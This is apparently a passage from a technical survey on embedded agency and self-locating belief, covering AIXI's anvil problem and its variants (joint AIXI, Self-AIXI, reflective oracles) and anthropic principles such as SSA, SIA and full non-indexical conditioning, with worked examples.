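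Even the narrower argument needs a qualification for an ideal Solomonoff inductor, which does treat its own existence as evidence, but only up to a limit. Consider a program that simulates a universe with chance events, looks for a certain kind of camera and prints what the camera records. In a simulated history where no such camera arises, the program prints nothing, so that history adds nothing to the prior probability of the agent's data. If the camera arises in one history in a billion, the theory loses about 30 bits, so the agent's existence counts against it. But a slightly longer program could keep generating histories until one contains the camera. If that instruction adds 10 bits to the program, no theory loses more than 10 bits for making the agent unlikely, however unlikely the agent is.

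### Hypotheses that are too large for the agent

A bounded agent may be unable to represent the correct hypothesis about its world. Soares considers the obvious way to make Solomonoff induction physically possible, which is to allow only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps between observations. An inductor needs far more than t steps to run all of these programs. Any program that simulates a world containing the inductor must carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit, and the inductor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

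Raising l and t doesn't help, because the inductor grows along with its hypotheses. Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it can't compute. It would need a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of calculations it hasn't carried out. No satisfactory theory existed when he wrote in 2015.

Kosoy conceded to Filan that a computable agent with a Cartesian design might discover the kind of hypothesis she proposes, which looks for the agent's source code in the universe. It would then behave as though its designers had built it to use such hypotheses. AIXI, an ideal agent, can't do this because it is uncomputable and its source code would be infinitely long, so a hypothesis that included the code would have no weight. An agent with access to a computer that could run a short version of its code could state the hypothesis in a finite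 number of bits. Kosoy said that she and Appel were still somewhat confused about this, and that it would remove only some of the problems. She also thought it mattered for predicting what a Cartesian agent would do, since the agent might end up with a very different hypothesis from the one its design suggests.

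## What AIXI and its variants assume about their own existence

AIXI is the best-known agent that takes its own existence for granted, and critics have long objected that it could destroy itself without foreseeing the consequences. Defenders reply that AIXI allows for its own death because the probabilities in its semimeasure can sum to less than one, and the shortfall can be read as the probability of dying. Other researchers have redesigned AIXI as part of the world that computes it. The resulting agents differ in whether they can represent possibilities such as "I am not being run" or "I am run ten times".

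### The anvil problem

Demski and Garrabrant offer AIXI as a theoretical model of Alexei, their video-game player. A player is unharmed when a character dies, and the worry is that AIXI would be as careless with the computer that runs it as a player can be with a character. Suppose a close approximation to AIXI controls a robot, and pulling one of the robot's levers drops an anvil on the processor, which ends the calculation. AIXI would still evaluate pulling the lever by considering what the environment would return next, which action would then be best, and so on to the last cycle, as if it would still be there to choose. Critics call this the anvil problem.

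AIXI can foresee the damage in the sense that it can represent its destruction as a blank screen and actions that have no effect. Some environment programs simulate a crushed robot, then print black frames and zero rewards forever, regardless of AIXI's actions. If AIXI gives these programs enough weight, it leaves the lever alone.

The data give AIXI little reason to favour those programs, though. Ordinary physics predicts that the camera will be crushed, but the bridge from camera to inputs also has to specify what AIXI receives after that. Bridges that produce black frames, noise or silence all fit the history so far. So does one that repeats the last reward forever, which would make the anvil attractive if that reward was good. The robot can learn from a scratched lens and watch anvils flatten other machines, but it can't observe the complete destruction of its own hardware.

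### The missing probability as death

AIXI's defenders emphasise the case in which a program in the prior stops printing. Because some programs do, the probabilities of the possible next percepts (each an observation together with its reward) can sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They do so because a policy specifies actions only for histories that end in a percept, so the agent cannot act again if no percept arrives.

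Suppose AIXI is considering an action in the last cycle. It expects percept A with probability 0.6 and percept B with probability 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.1. A carries a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.5. The action is worth

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

The gap adds nothing to the sum, so AIXI behaves as if death gave a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove this in general. They fill every gap in an environment with an extra percept that carries zero reward and then repeats forever, and show that every policy keeps the same value.

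Their proof uses a recursive version of AIXI's formula, which counts every reward the agent survives to collect. Hutter's one-line formula counts fewer, because its last sum covers only the programs that return a percept in every cycle up to m. A program that stops early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it gave before it stopped.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent chooses. When there is a gap, the subtraction can reverse the agent's preferences, because it lowers the other rewards while the reward for death stays at zero. The table compares the action above, labelled "gamble", with two others.

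| Action | What AIXI expects | Value with rewards from 0 to 1 | Value after subtracting 1 from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | A reward of 0.78 for certain | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Gamble | A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3, gap of 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Jump | Gap of 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the original scale AIXI waits, and jumping is its last choice. On the shifted scale it jumps, and waiting is its last choice.

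Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its true environment. If no reward is negative and some course of action is worth more than zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest designers could use this as a tripwire, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit a suicidal agent would also pose a safety risk.

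The reversal is a reason to be cautious about the death interpretation. An agent with a considered view of its own death would not change that view because someone added a constant to every reward. Death has a value of 0 because a term is left out of the sum, not because anyone judged how bad death is.

AIXI itself has to estimate the danger, and its estimate falls as it survives. Suppose the true environment has the same probabilities in every cycle, 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for the gap, while a safe alternative has probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Either percept is only 0.9 times as likely in the risky environment as in the safe one. If AIXI starts with equal credence in both, its odds on the risky environment after n cycles are 0.9ⁿ to 1. After 50 cycles they are about 1 to 194, although the danger in the next cycle is still 0.1. Only the agent's death would count in favour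 of the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger tends to zero along the history it actually experiences.

The reasoning is sound, though they find it counterintuitive. An agent in the risky environment has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 50 cycles. If many agents were split evenly between the two environments, about 99.5 per cent of those still alive after 50 cycles would be in the safe one, so a survivor that reasons like AIXI is usually right.

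An agent that avoids all danger doesn't get this evidence. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one action that is always safe and another that amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never learns from experience whether jumping would be fatal. It becomes certain that it will live forever, but it may still believe that it could die by jumping. It would be sensible to think of the anvil this way, but AIXI does so only if its prior already gives enough weight to programs in which the anvil is fatal.

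### The missing probability as ignorance

The gap also has a purely technical cause. Some programs compute forever without printing another symbol, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the prior has to include them. Such a program may simply have failed to make a prediction, rather than describing a dangerous world. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the gap tends to match the chance of death, and they propose treating the gap as ignorance about what comes next.

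On this interpretation, the semimeasure sets a minimum probability for each event, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. If A and B are the only possible percepts, the probability of A could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7. The agent's belief is then a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and the agent needs a rule for valuing an action when the distributions disagree.

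Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. Let X be the payoff of a history and ν the semimeasure, which gives the set of all endless histories a probability of 1. The integral is

$$C_\nu(X) = \int_0^{\infty} \nu(X \ge z)\,dz - \int_{-\infty}^{0} \big[1 - \nu(X \ge z)\big]\,dz$$

For each level z, ν(X ≥ z) is the guaranteed probability of a payoff of at least z. If ν is an ordinary probability distribution, adding up these probabilities over all levels gives the usual expected value. The second integral accounts for negative payoffs.

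In the example, both percepts pay at least 0.5, so payoffs up to that level are guaranteed with probability 1. Only A pays more, so between 0.5 and 1 the guarantee is 0.6. The gamble is worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.80$$

Assigning the whole gap to B gives the same figure, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. For these semimeasures, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it is maximising its worst-case expected value.

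If a percept C with a reward of 0 is also possible, although the semimeasure gives it no probability, then each payoff level above 0 and up to 0.5 is guaranteed with probability only 0.9, because the gap might belong to C. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, the same as under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values agree whenever the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. They agree because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as no continuation.

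If zero is not a possible reward, the two interpretations can favour different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1 in each cycle, while action 2 gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. On the death interpretation, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. The Choquet integral assigns the lowest possible reward, 1, to every cycle without a reward, which raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3. An agent using the death interpretation therefore chooses action 1, while one using the ignorance interpretation chooses action 2.

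The Choquet integral also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of every action in the last cycle by exactly 1, because the worst possible reward shifts with the others. If the lowest reward is 0.5 before the shift, the gamble is worth 0.80 and waiting is worth 0.78. After the shift, they are worth −0.20 and −0.22, so the gamble is still better than waiting. Jumping never beats another action, since it is worth only the lowest reward.

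Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead normalise its predictions by dividing each probability by their sum. A would then have a probability of 2/3 and B of 1/3, and the gamble would be worth about 0.83. Designers who do want the gap to mean death can choose the value of death themselves, because Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI accepts a utility for histories that end as well as for those that continue. That would fix the reversal in the table, but the designers would have to decide how bad death is.

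On either interpretation, the gap concerns the next percept. It helps answer whether the agent ever received anything, since the first input rules out every program that prints none. But the gap can't express the possibility that nothing is carrying out this calculation. AIXI's formula weighs silence like any other response from the environment, and none of its hypotheses include the calculation itself.

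### Why AIXI does not count its runs

Suppose AIXI replaces G in the original ten-run example, ignoring that no robot could compute it. One environment program simulates a world where the coin falls heads and prints what the robot's sensors record, and another does the same for tails. AIXI's formula adds up the weights of the programs whose output matches the robot's observations, and each program prints only one sequence. The tails program may also simulate nine other machines, but its weight depends only on its length.

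If these two programs are equally long and no others matter, AIXI's credence in tails is 1/2. Buying a ticket at price x has an expected gain of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x = \tfrac{1}{2} - x$$

so AIXI pays at most 0.50. Nine million simulators would make no difference unless they changed the length of the program. There are also programs that print the inputs of a simulator instead of the robot's. They fit the history equally well and exist only for tails, so they raise AIXI's credence in tails. But their contribution again depends on their length, and nine simulators that take many bits to locate can add less weight than one that is easy to locate.

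AIXI's rewards don't reflect the number of runs either. Its formula adds up rewards over time along a single history, and in that history the winning ticket pays off once. If the experimenter included the combined winnings of all the machines in the reward signal, the tails program would output a gain of 10(1 − x), and AIXI with a credence of 1/2 would pay up to 10/11. AIXI would then respond to the number of runs, but only because the experimenter had already counted them in the reward.

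AIXI can predict that ten bodies will move when it acts, because a tails program can pass the action it receives to the robot and to nine simulated robots. This is like playing a game with a controller that moves ten characters. But AIXI's hypotheses can't represent each of the ten as working out the same choice.

*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models copying explicitly. An agent's program and memory occupy a slot, which is roughly a robot body, and the environment can copy them to another slot or delete them. This makes "the agent's future rewards" ambiguous, so Orseau defines different agents for its different meanings. A slot-centred agent values only the rewards that reach one slot, while a copy-centred agent gives equal weight to the futures of all its direct copies.

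Orseau tests them with a choice that arises repeatedly. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′. Alternatively, it can have itself copied to another slot, where the copy receives R, while the original receives nothing and is deleted one step later. The slot-centred agent always stays. For the copy-centred agent, staying every time is worth R′/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step. Copying every time is worth R/(2 − γ), because half the weight always goes to an original with no reward and no future. It therefore accepts only if

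$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, R has to be more than 11 times R′, whereas ordinary AIXI accepts as soon as R exceeds R′. Any instance that is still making choices remembers only the rewards of copies that survived, so AIXI never expects to be the original that the environment deletes.

The copy-centred agent does represent its copies, but it averages their rewards, so it values ten copies that each earn 1 the same as one copy that earns 1. Adding the rewards up instead would cause a different problem, since the total could become infinite if copies multiplied faster than discounting reduced their rewards.

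### Agents computed by their environment

In Orseau's slots, something outside the world still works out what each agent does. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already gone further and removed the outside computer. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then rewrite both. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so that it determines how much computation the agent gets. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most a fixed length, with the highest value of V, where

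$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here πₜ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at time t, and ρ gives the probability of each possible content given the earlier ones. The utility function u scores the history up to time t, and γₜ is the discount. The formula no longer contains actions or observations. The only thing left to choose is the initial program, and the programmers choose it.

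Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 after that. Stray patterns from elsewhere in the grid can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one that protects it longest. The anvil problem doesn't arise, because a crushed agent is a later state of the grid with a low utility.

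This framework can describe an agent that has stopped running but not one that never ran, because the calculation begins with π₁ already in place. It can also describe ten runs, because Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to cover the entire environment after the first step, and u could count working copies in it. Programmers using the framework must decide whether to score only the robot's money or the combined winnings. In the ten-run example, they would write a G that pays up to 0.50 if they scored only the robot's money, and up to 10/11 if they scored the combined winnings.

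However, these beliefs are the programmers', and the best program need not represent ρ or u at all. It might survive by reflex. Orseau and Ring say their framework makes it possible to ask who the agent is and which environments most probably produced it, but they answer neither question. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the framework's most extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

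### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

A less drastic approach keeps AIXI's actions and percepts but allows its hypotheses to include machines like itself. Ordinary AIXI can't do this because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor at MIRI addressed this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?", even when the machine consults the same oracle.

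Such questions can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, here 1/2. It answers yes half the time, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and there is no contradiction.

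With this oracle, AIXI and the environments it considers are equally hard to compute, so a hypothesis can contain another agent of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. An ordinary computer can approximate one reflective oracle ever more closely, so reflective AIXI has a randomised algorithm that can stop at any time and return its best answer so far. The main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

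A hypothesis in reflective AIXI can describe an environment where ten machines run the agent's algorithm. It still predicts a single stream of percepts, so it doesn't specify which machine the agent is or add up the machines' rewards. A hypothesis can also describe an environment where no machine runs the algorithm. The agent's actions enter that environment from outside and may still affect it, so the hypothesis doesn't mean that the agent isn't being run.

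Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts what it will do later and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. Ordinary AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every future cycle. For Self-AIXI to work, the policies it considers must include an optimal one, and reflective oracles can ensure this.

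Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour, so unlike ordinary AIXI it can expect to make mistakes. But it treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing about the world by discovering what it tends to do. It has beliefs about what it will do but none about where or how many times it is being computed, and by itself it cannot express hypotheses such as "I am not being run" or "I am run ten times".

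### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to model AIXI as part of its world is to have the same hypotheses explain both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats its history of alternating actions and percepts as a single string, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole string.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one under which it has a 0.9 chance of buying a ticket and one under which it has a 0.1 chance. When it considers buying, it weights the first hypothesis nine times as heavily as the second. When it considers declining, it reverses the weights. Standard AIXI would keep them equal, since its environment programs receive actions as inputs and don't predict them. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory,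 which judges an action by what taking it would indicate about the world.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, one that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. If a 10-bit program describes this environment to standard AIXI, the percepts surprise it by at most 10 bits in total. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a string to show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's total surprise at the percepts grows without limit. On those sequences, it never becomes reliably certain that the next percept will match its action, however many copied bits it has seen.

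Normalisation solves the problem by dividing each percept's probability by the sum of them all. If joint AIXI gives the right percept a probability of 0.700 and the wrong one 0.001, then 0.299 is missing, and normalising raises the right percept's probability to about 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalisation, joint AIXI eventually predicts correctly in any deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever the actions are. In the copying environment, the wrong percept's probability must therefore become negligible compared with the right one's, so the unnormalised agent's uncertainty comes almost entirely from the missing probability. On the death interpretation, the agent would keep treating that missing probability as the chance that a harmless environment is about to kill it, which is further reason to doubt that interpretation.

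Whether joint AIXI can learn an environment that involves chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think their positive result probably doesn't extend to such environments. Their negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI would pick its own. It might never produce a sequence that interferes with its learning, so nobody knows how well it would learn in practice.

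They also describe a compromise that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, then weights it by how well it predicted the percepts alone. The resulting mixture gives every percept sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that standard AIXI gives it, so its total surprise in the copying environment stays limited.

Joint AIXI can almost express "I am not being run". Its string can end where an action should come, which would mean that the world continued up to that point and the agent then failed to act. But this possibility doesn't affect its choices, because joint AIXI evaluates each action by assuming it has taken that action and predicting the percept that follows. It also can't express "I am run ten times" as a fact about itself, because a program that simulates ten machines, each producing the same string, still prints that string only once.

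### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) combines several of these ideas. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each a joint description of the agent and everything it interacts with, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. A reflective oracle ensures that the true universe is among their hypotheses, even if it contains other agents of the same kind, so the agents can predict others that are predicting them.

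The paper is mainly about what agents can infer from their similarity to one another. A universe with two agents that share a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a Solomonoff-style prior assigns it a higher probability. An agent with this prior then treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent defects if it treats its twin's choice as independent of its own, but an embedded agent cooperates because it expects its twin to make the same choice.

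In the ten-run example, such an agent could consider a universe in which ten machines run its program, and it would expect all ten to buy if it buys. But it would treat the other nine as agents that resemble it, and their winnings would matter to it only if its own reward depended on them. Each instance of G bears only its own gains and losses, unlike the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, who affect each other's payoffs. So knowing that the others will act alike doesn't raise the price a self-interested instance should pay, which still equals its credence in tails. The agent also can't consider the hypothesis that nothing is running it, because every universe it considers contains the agent by definition.

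## Credence about which instance one is

If any of several machines might be running an agent, the agent has to divide its credence among them. Philosophers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1970s, usually using examples about people and their duplicates rather than programs.

Their basic tool is the centred world. A possible world is a complete way for everything to be. A centred world is a possible world w together with a designated individual i and a time t, so it specifies what the world is like, who one is and what time it is. Self-locating credence is credence divided among the centred worlds of one possible world. At any moment, the ten-run example has two possible worlds, one for each result of the toss, and eleven centred worlds, one for each position G could be in.

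If nothing in a world runs G, that world has no centre for G to occupy. An agent that spreads its credence over its own centred worlds therefore assumes that something runs it, as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI, it can consider which of several runs it is.

### Elga's argument for equal credence

The best-known principle for dividing credence within one world comes from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he learns, from a message he knows to be true, that the Philosophy Defense Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences match his exactly, down to reading this message, and the Force will torture the duplicate if the duplicate does not surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and to being the duplicate, and should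 therefore surrender.

Dr. Evil and his duplicate both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, so he can't tell from this memory which of them he is. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they share a possible world and the individuals at their centres can't tell their situations apart. His principle of indifference is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". G's ten positions after tails are similar in this sense.

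Elga does not simply assume the principle. He imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and that Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about the person who wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 0.10, because he knows the chance and has learned nothing about the toss.
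2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 0.10, because the duplication happens in the same way after either result.
3. If he learned only that either the coin fell heads and he is Al, or it fell tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 0.10.

The second and third claims imply that "heads and Al" is one ninth as probable as "tails and Al" and one ninth as probable as "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a total credence of 0.90, each gets 0.45. "Heads and Al" then gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and duplicate". The total credence in being Al is 0.50, and removing the irrelevant coin does not change it.

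Elga supports the third claim with a variant in which only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Al knew before he fell asleep that somebody would wake in exactly this state however the coin landed, so Elga concludes that Al learns nothing about the toss by waking.

This step is the weak point. Suppose the person who wakes in the original case has a credence of 0.90 in being Al. His credence in "heads and Al" is then 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and his credence in "tails and duplicate" is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads rises to 0.50. The third claim holds only for someone who already divides his credence equally, so it can't be used to persuade anyone who doubts the principle. Someone who thinks one position deserves more weight than another, perhaps because it is easier to specify, can reject the claim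 without contradicting himself. Weatherson (2005) objects more generally, in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, that indifference treats uncertainty as if it were risk.

Equal credence is still a reasonable default when nothing distinguishes the positions. After tails, it gives each of G's ten positions a credence of 1/10. Elga admits some discomfort about where this leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his mental state, that would be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

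The principle does not determine G's credence in tails, so G needs another rule to compare heads with tails. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to indistinguishable predicaments in different possible worlds, since that would make being a brain in a vat as credible as living an ordinary life.

### Sleeping Beauty and two rules for comparing worlds

Statisticians rarely need such a rule. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024) points out that the standard model of a random experiment assumes an observer who exists beforehand and whose existence does not depend on the result. The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga brought to wide attention in 2000, drops the related assumption that the observer faces the result only once.

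Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then put her to sleep again. If the coin fell tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. She knows the plan but can't tell which day it is. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

David Lewis argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake like this however the coin landed. Elga argued for 1/3. He used a principle of indifference to treat "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" as equally credible. If the researchers told Beauty it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the coin is fair. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as credible as "tails and Monday", and each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. On Lewis's answer, learning that it is Monday would raise Beauty's credence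 in heads to 2/3. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds this ridiculous, because she then knows nothing relevant that other well-rested people don't.

These answers follow from two general rules, both named by Nick Bostrom. He defended the self-sampling assumption (SSA) in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. An agent following SSA keeps its ordinary credence in each possible world, then reasons as if it were drawn at random from the actual observers in some reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives each possible world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in the agent's situation it contains. Neal calls this rule SSA+SIA because he uses "SIA" only for the change in the worlds' weights. If the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings, SSA gives her a credence of 1/2 in heads, and SIA gives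 1/3.

In the ten-run example, if the reference class for SSA contains only the runs of G, heads and tails each keep a credence of 1/2. The half for tails is split equally among its ten runs, so each gets 1/20. Under SIA, tails has ten times the weight of heads, so each of the eleven possible positions gets a credence of 1/11.

| G's credence in | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Being the robot after heads | 1/2 | 1/11 |
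| Being the robot after tails | 1/20 | 1/11 |
| Being a particular simulator after tails | 1/20 | 1/11 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 10/11, about 0.91 |
| Being the robot | 0.55 | 2/11, about 0.18 |
| Tails, after learning that it is the robot | 1/11, about 0.09 | 1/2 |

SIA's figure for tails also depends on whether recordings count as runs, while SSA's stays at 1/2 either way.

Neal's case for the SIA answer uses a companion, the Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands. If the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads a credence of 1/3, because after heads she would be awake on only one of his two days. Beauty has the same information and can follow his reasoning, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree. The same argument applies to G. Suppose a second program runs in all ten machines however the coin lands, and one of its instances finds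 G running beside it. That instance was certain to find G after tails and had a 1 in 10 chance after heads, so its credence in tails should be 10/11.

A defender of SSA can reply that the companion might have found G absent, while G could not have found itself absent. The two sides differ mainly on this point. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) sides with the outsider and finds that Elga's reasoning agrees with an outsider's even when the coin is unfair or Beauty wakes many times.

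### Reference classes and strange predictions

The most common objection to SSA is that its results depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose the class contains K other observers besides the runs of G. Being a run of G then has probability 1/(K + 1) after heads and 10/(K + 10) after tails, and G's credence in tails is

$$P(\text{tails}) = \frac{\tfrac{10}{K+10}}{\tfrac{10}{K+10} + \tfrac{1}{K+1}}$$

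With no other observers, the credence is 0.50. If G also counts the experimenter, it rises to 20/31, or about 0.65. With 100 other observers in G it is 0.90, and it approaches SIA's 10/11 as G grows. Neal shows that SIA doesn't have this problem, because the size of G cancels out of the calculation as long as G includes everyone who might have the agent's evidence.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many people accept as partly subjective. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, and whether the experimenter belongs in the same class as G makes no difference to the coin. A reference class is especially hard to define when the observers may be programs. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik asks whether a few lines of code that print one of their own variables, or an arrow that points at itself, would count as an observer.

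SSA also leads to odd predictions. Suppose the robot starts in the morning and knows that it is the robot. The experimenter will toss the coin in the evening and start the nine simulators only if it lands tails. If the reference class includes those later runs, the robot's credence in tails before the toss is 1/11, even though the coin is fair. With a billion simulators, the robot would be almost certain of heads.

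Bostrom takes this further in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Adam and Eve, the only people so far, know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Say the deer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, and a child would bring the number of people who ever live to two billion. The probability of being among the first two people is 1 if the deer comes and one in a billion if it doesn't. Adam's credence that the deer will come is then about 99.999 per cent.

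The same reasoning underlies the doomsday argument, according to which humanity is likely to end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. In Neal's example, someone starts by giving equal credence to two totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 100 billion and 100 trillion. If she knows that she is roughly the 60 billionth, SSA moves her odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total. SIA cancels this shift because it first gives the larger total 1,000 times as much weight.

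Bostrom replies that SSA does not give Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution indicates that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, as a falling barometer indicates rain. An outside observer who knew the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000, and if Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have appeared. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, adds that such predictions involve no contradiction even if we call them backward causation, because nothing that happens later could undo the earlier event. These replies show that SSA is consistent, but Adam would still be confident of something that almost certainly won't happen. Bostrom finds the remaining consequences bad enough to look for a different theory.

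He presents it in *Observation Selection Theory*, the next chapter of the book. It applies sampling to observer-moments, brief segments of an observer's existence, and allows different moments to use different reference classes. A robot that knows it is the robot could then use a class containing only moments with that knowledge. Its credence in an evening toss would be 1/2, as common sense suggests.

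In the original example, an instance that doesn't know what it is has a credence of 0.50 in being the robot if the coin landed heads and 0.05 if it landed tails. By Bayes' rule, learning that it is the robot should lower its credence in tails from 1/2 to 1/11. On Bostrom's revised theory, its credence may stay at 1/2 because the reference class changes when it learns this. Neal considers this failure to respond to evidence unconvincing, and shows that observers whose reference classes include only their own kind can disagree with companions who know everything they know.

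### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA concerns cosmology. In Neal's version, two theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. Experiments that seemed to refute it would barely change her mind, because the chance of fraud or error would be far greater than one in a trillion.

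Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is still the better view and that its supporters should consider accepting this result. A variant of the ten-run example makes the result easier to accept. Suppose a billion machines run G after tails and one runs it after heads. Each instance has its own detector, which reports the result of the toss and is wrong once in a million times. By SIA, an instance whose detector reads "heads" should still favour tails by 1,000 to 1. If the experimenter repeated the whole procedure many times, about 1,000 instances would see a false "heads" for each one that saw a true one, so these odds match the frequencies, even though favouring tails sounds as stubborn as the philosopher's reasoning.

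The defence is weaker for cosmology, where nobody repeats the experiment and no known chance process determined which theory is true. If the theories disagree about how densely life fills a universe of fixed size, Neal thinks the philosopher is right, for the same reason that Beauty should agree with the Prince. If they disagree about the universe's size, he thinks the example supports no clear conclusion. Ćirković finds no compelling argument for SIA and regards it as an ad hoc way to escape the doomsday argument.

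### Conditioning on the existence of a matching run

Neal would give up both assumptions. In his alternative, full non-indexical conditioning, the agent updates on the fact that somebody with exactly its memories exists, irrelevant details included, but not on the fact that it is that somebody. This method needs no reference class.

In the ten-run example, some instance has exactly G's inputs whether the coin lands heads or tails. This evidence has probability 1 either way, so G's credence in tails stays at 1/2.

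Now give each run one bit of independent noise, such as the last digit of a temperature reading, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An instance sees a 0. After heads there is only one run, and the probability that it shows a 0 is 1/2. After tails, the probability that at least one of ten runs shows a 0 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 1023/1024. The credence in tails becomes

$$\frac{1023/1024}{1023/1024 + 1/2} = \frac{1023}{1535} \approx 0.67$$

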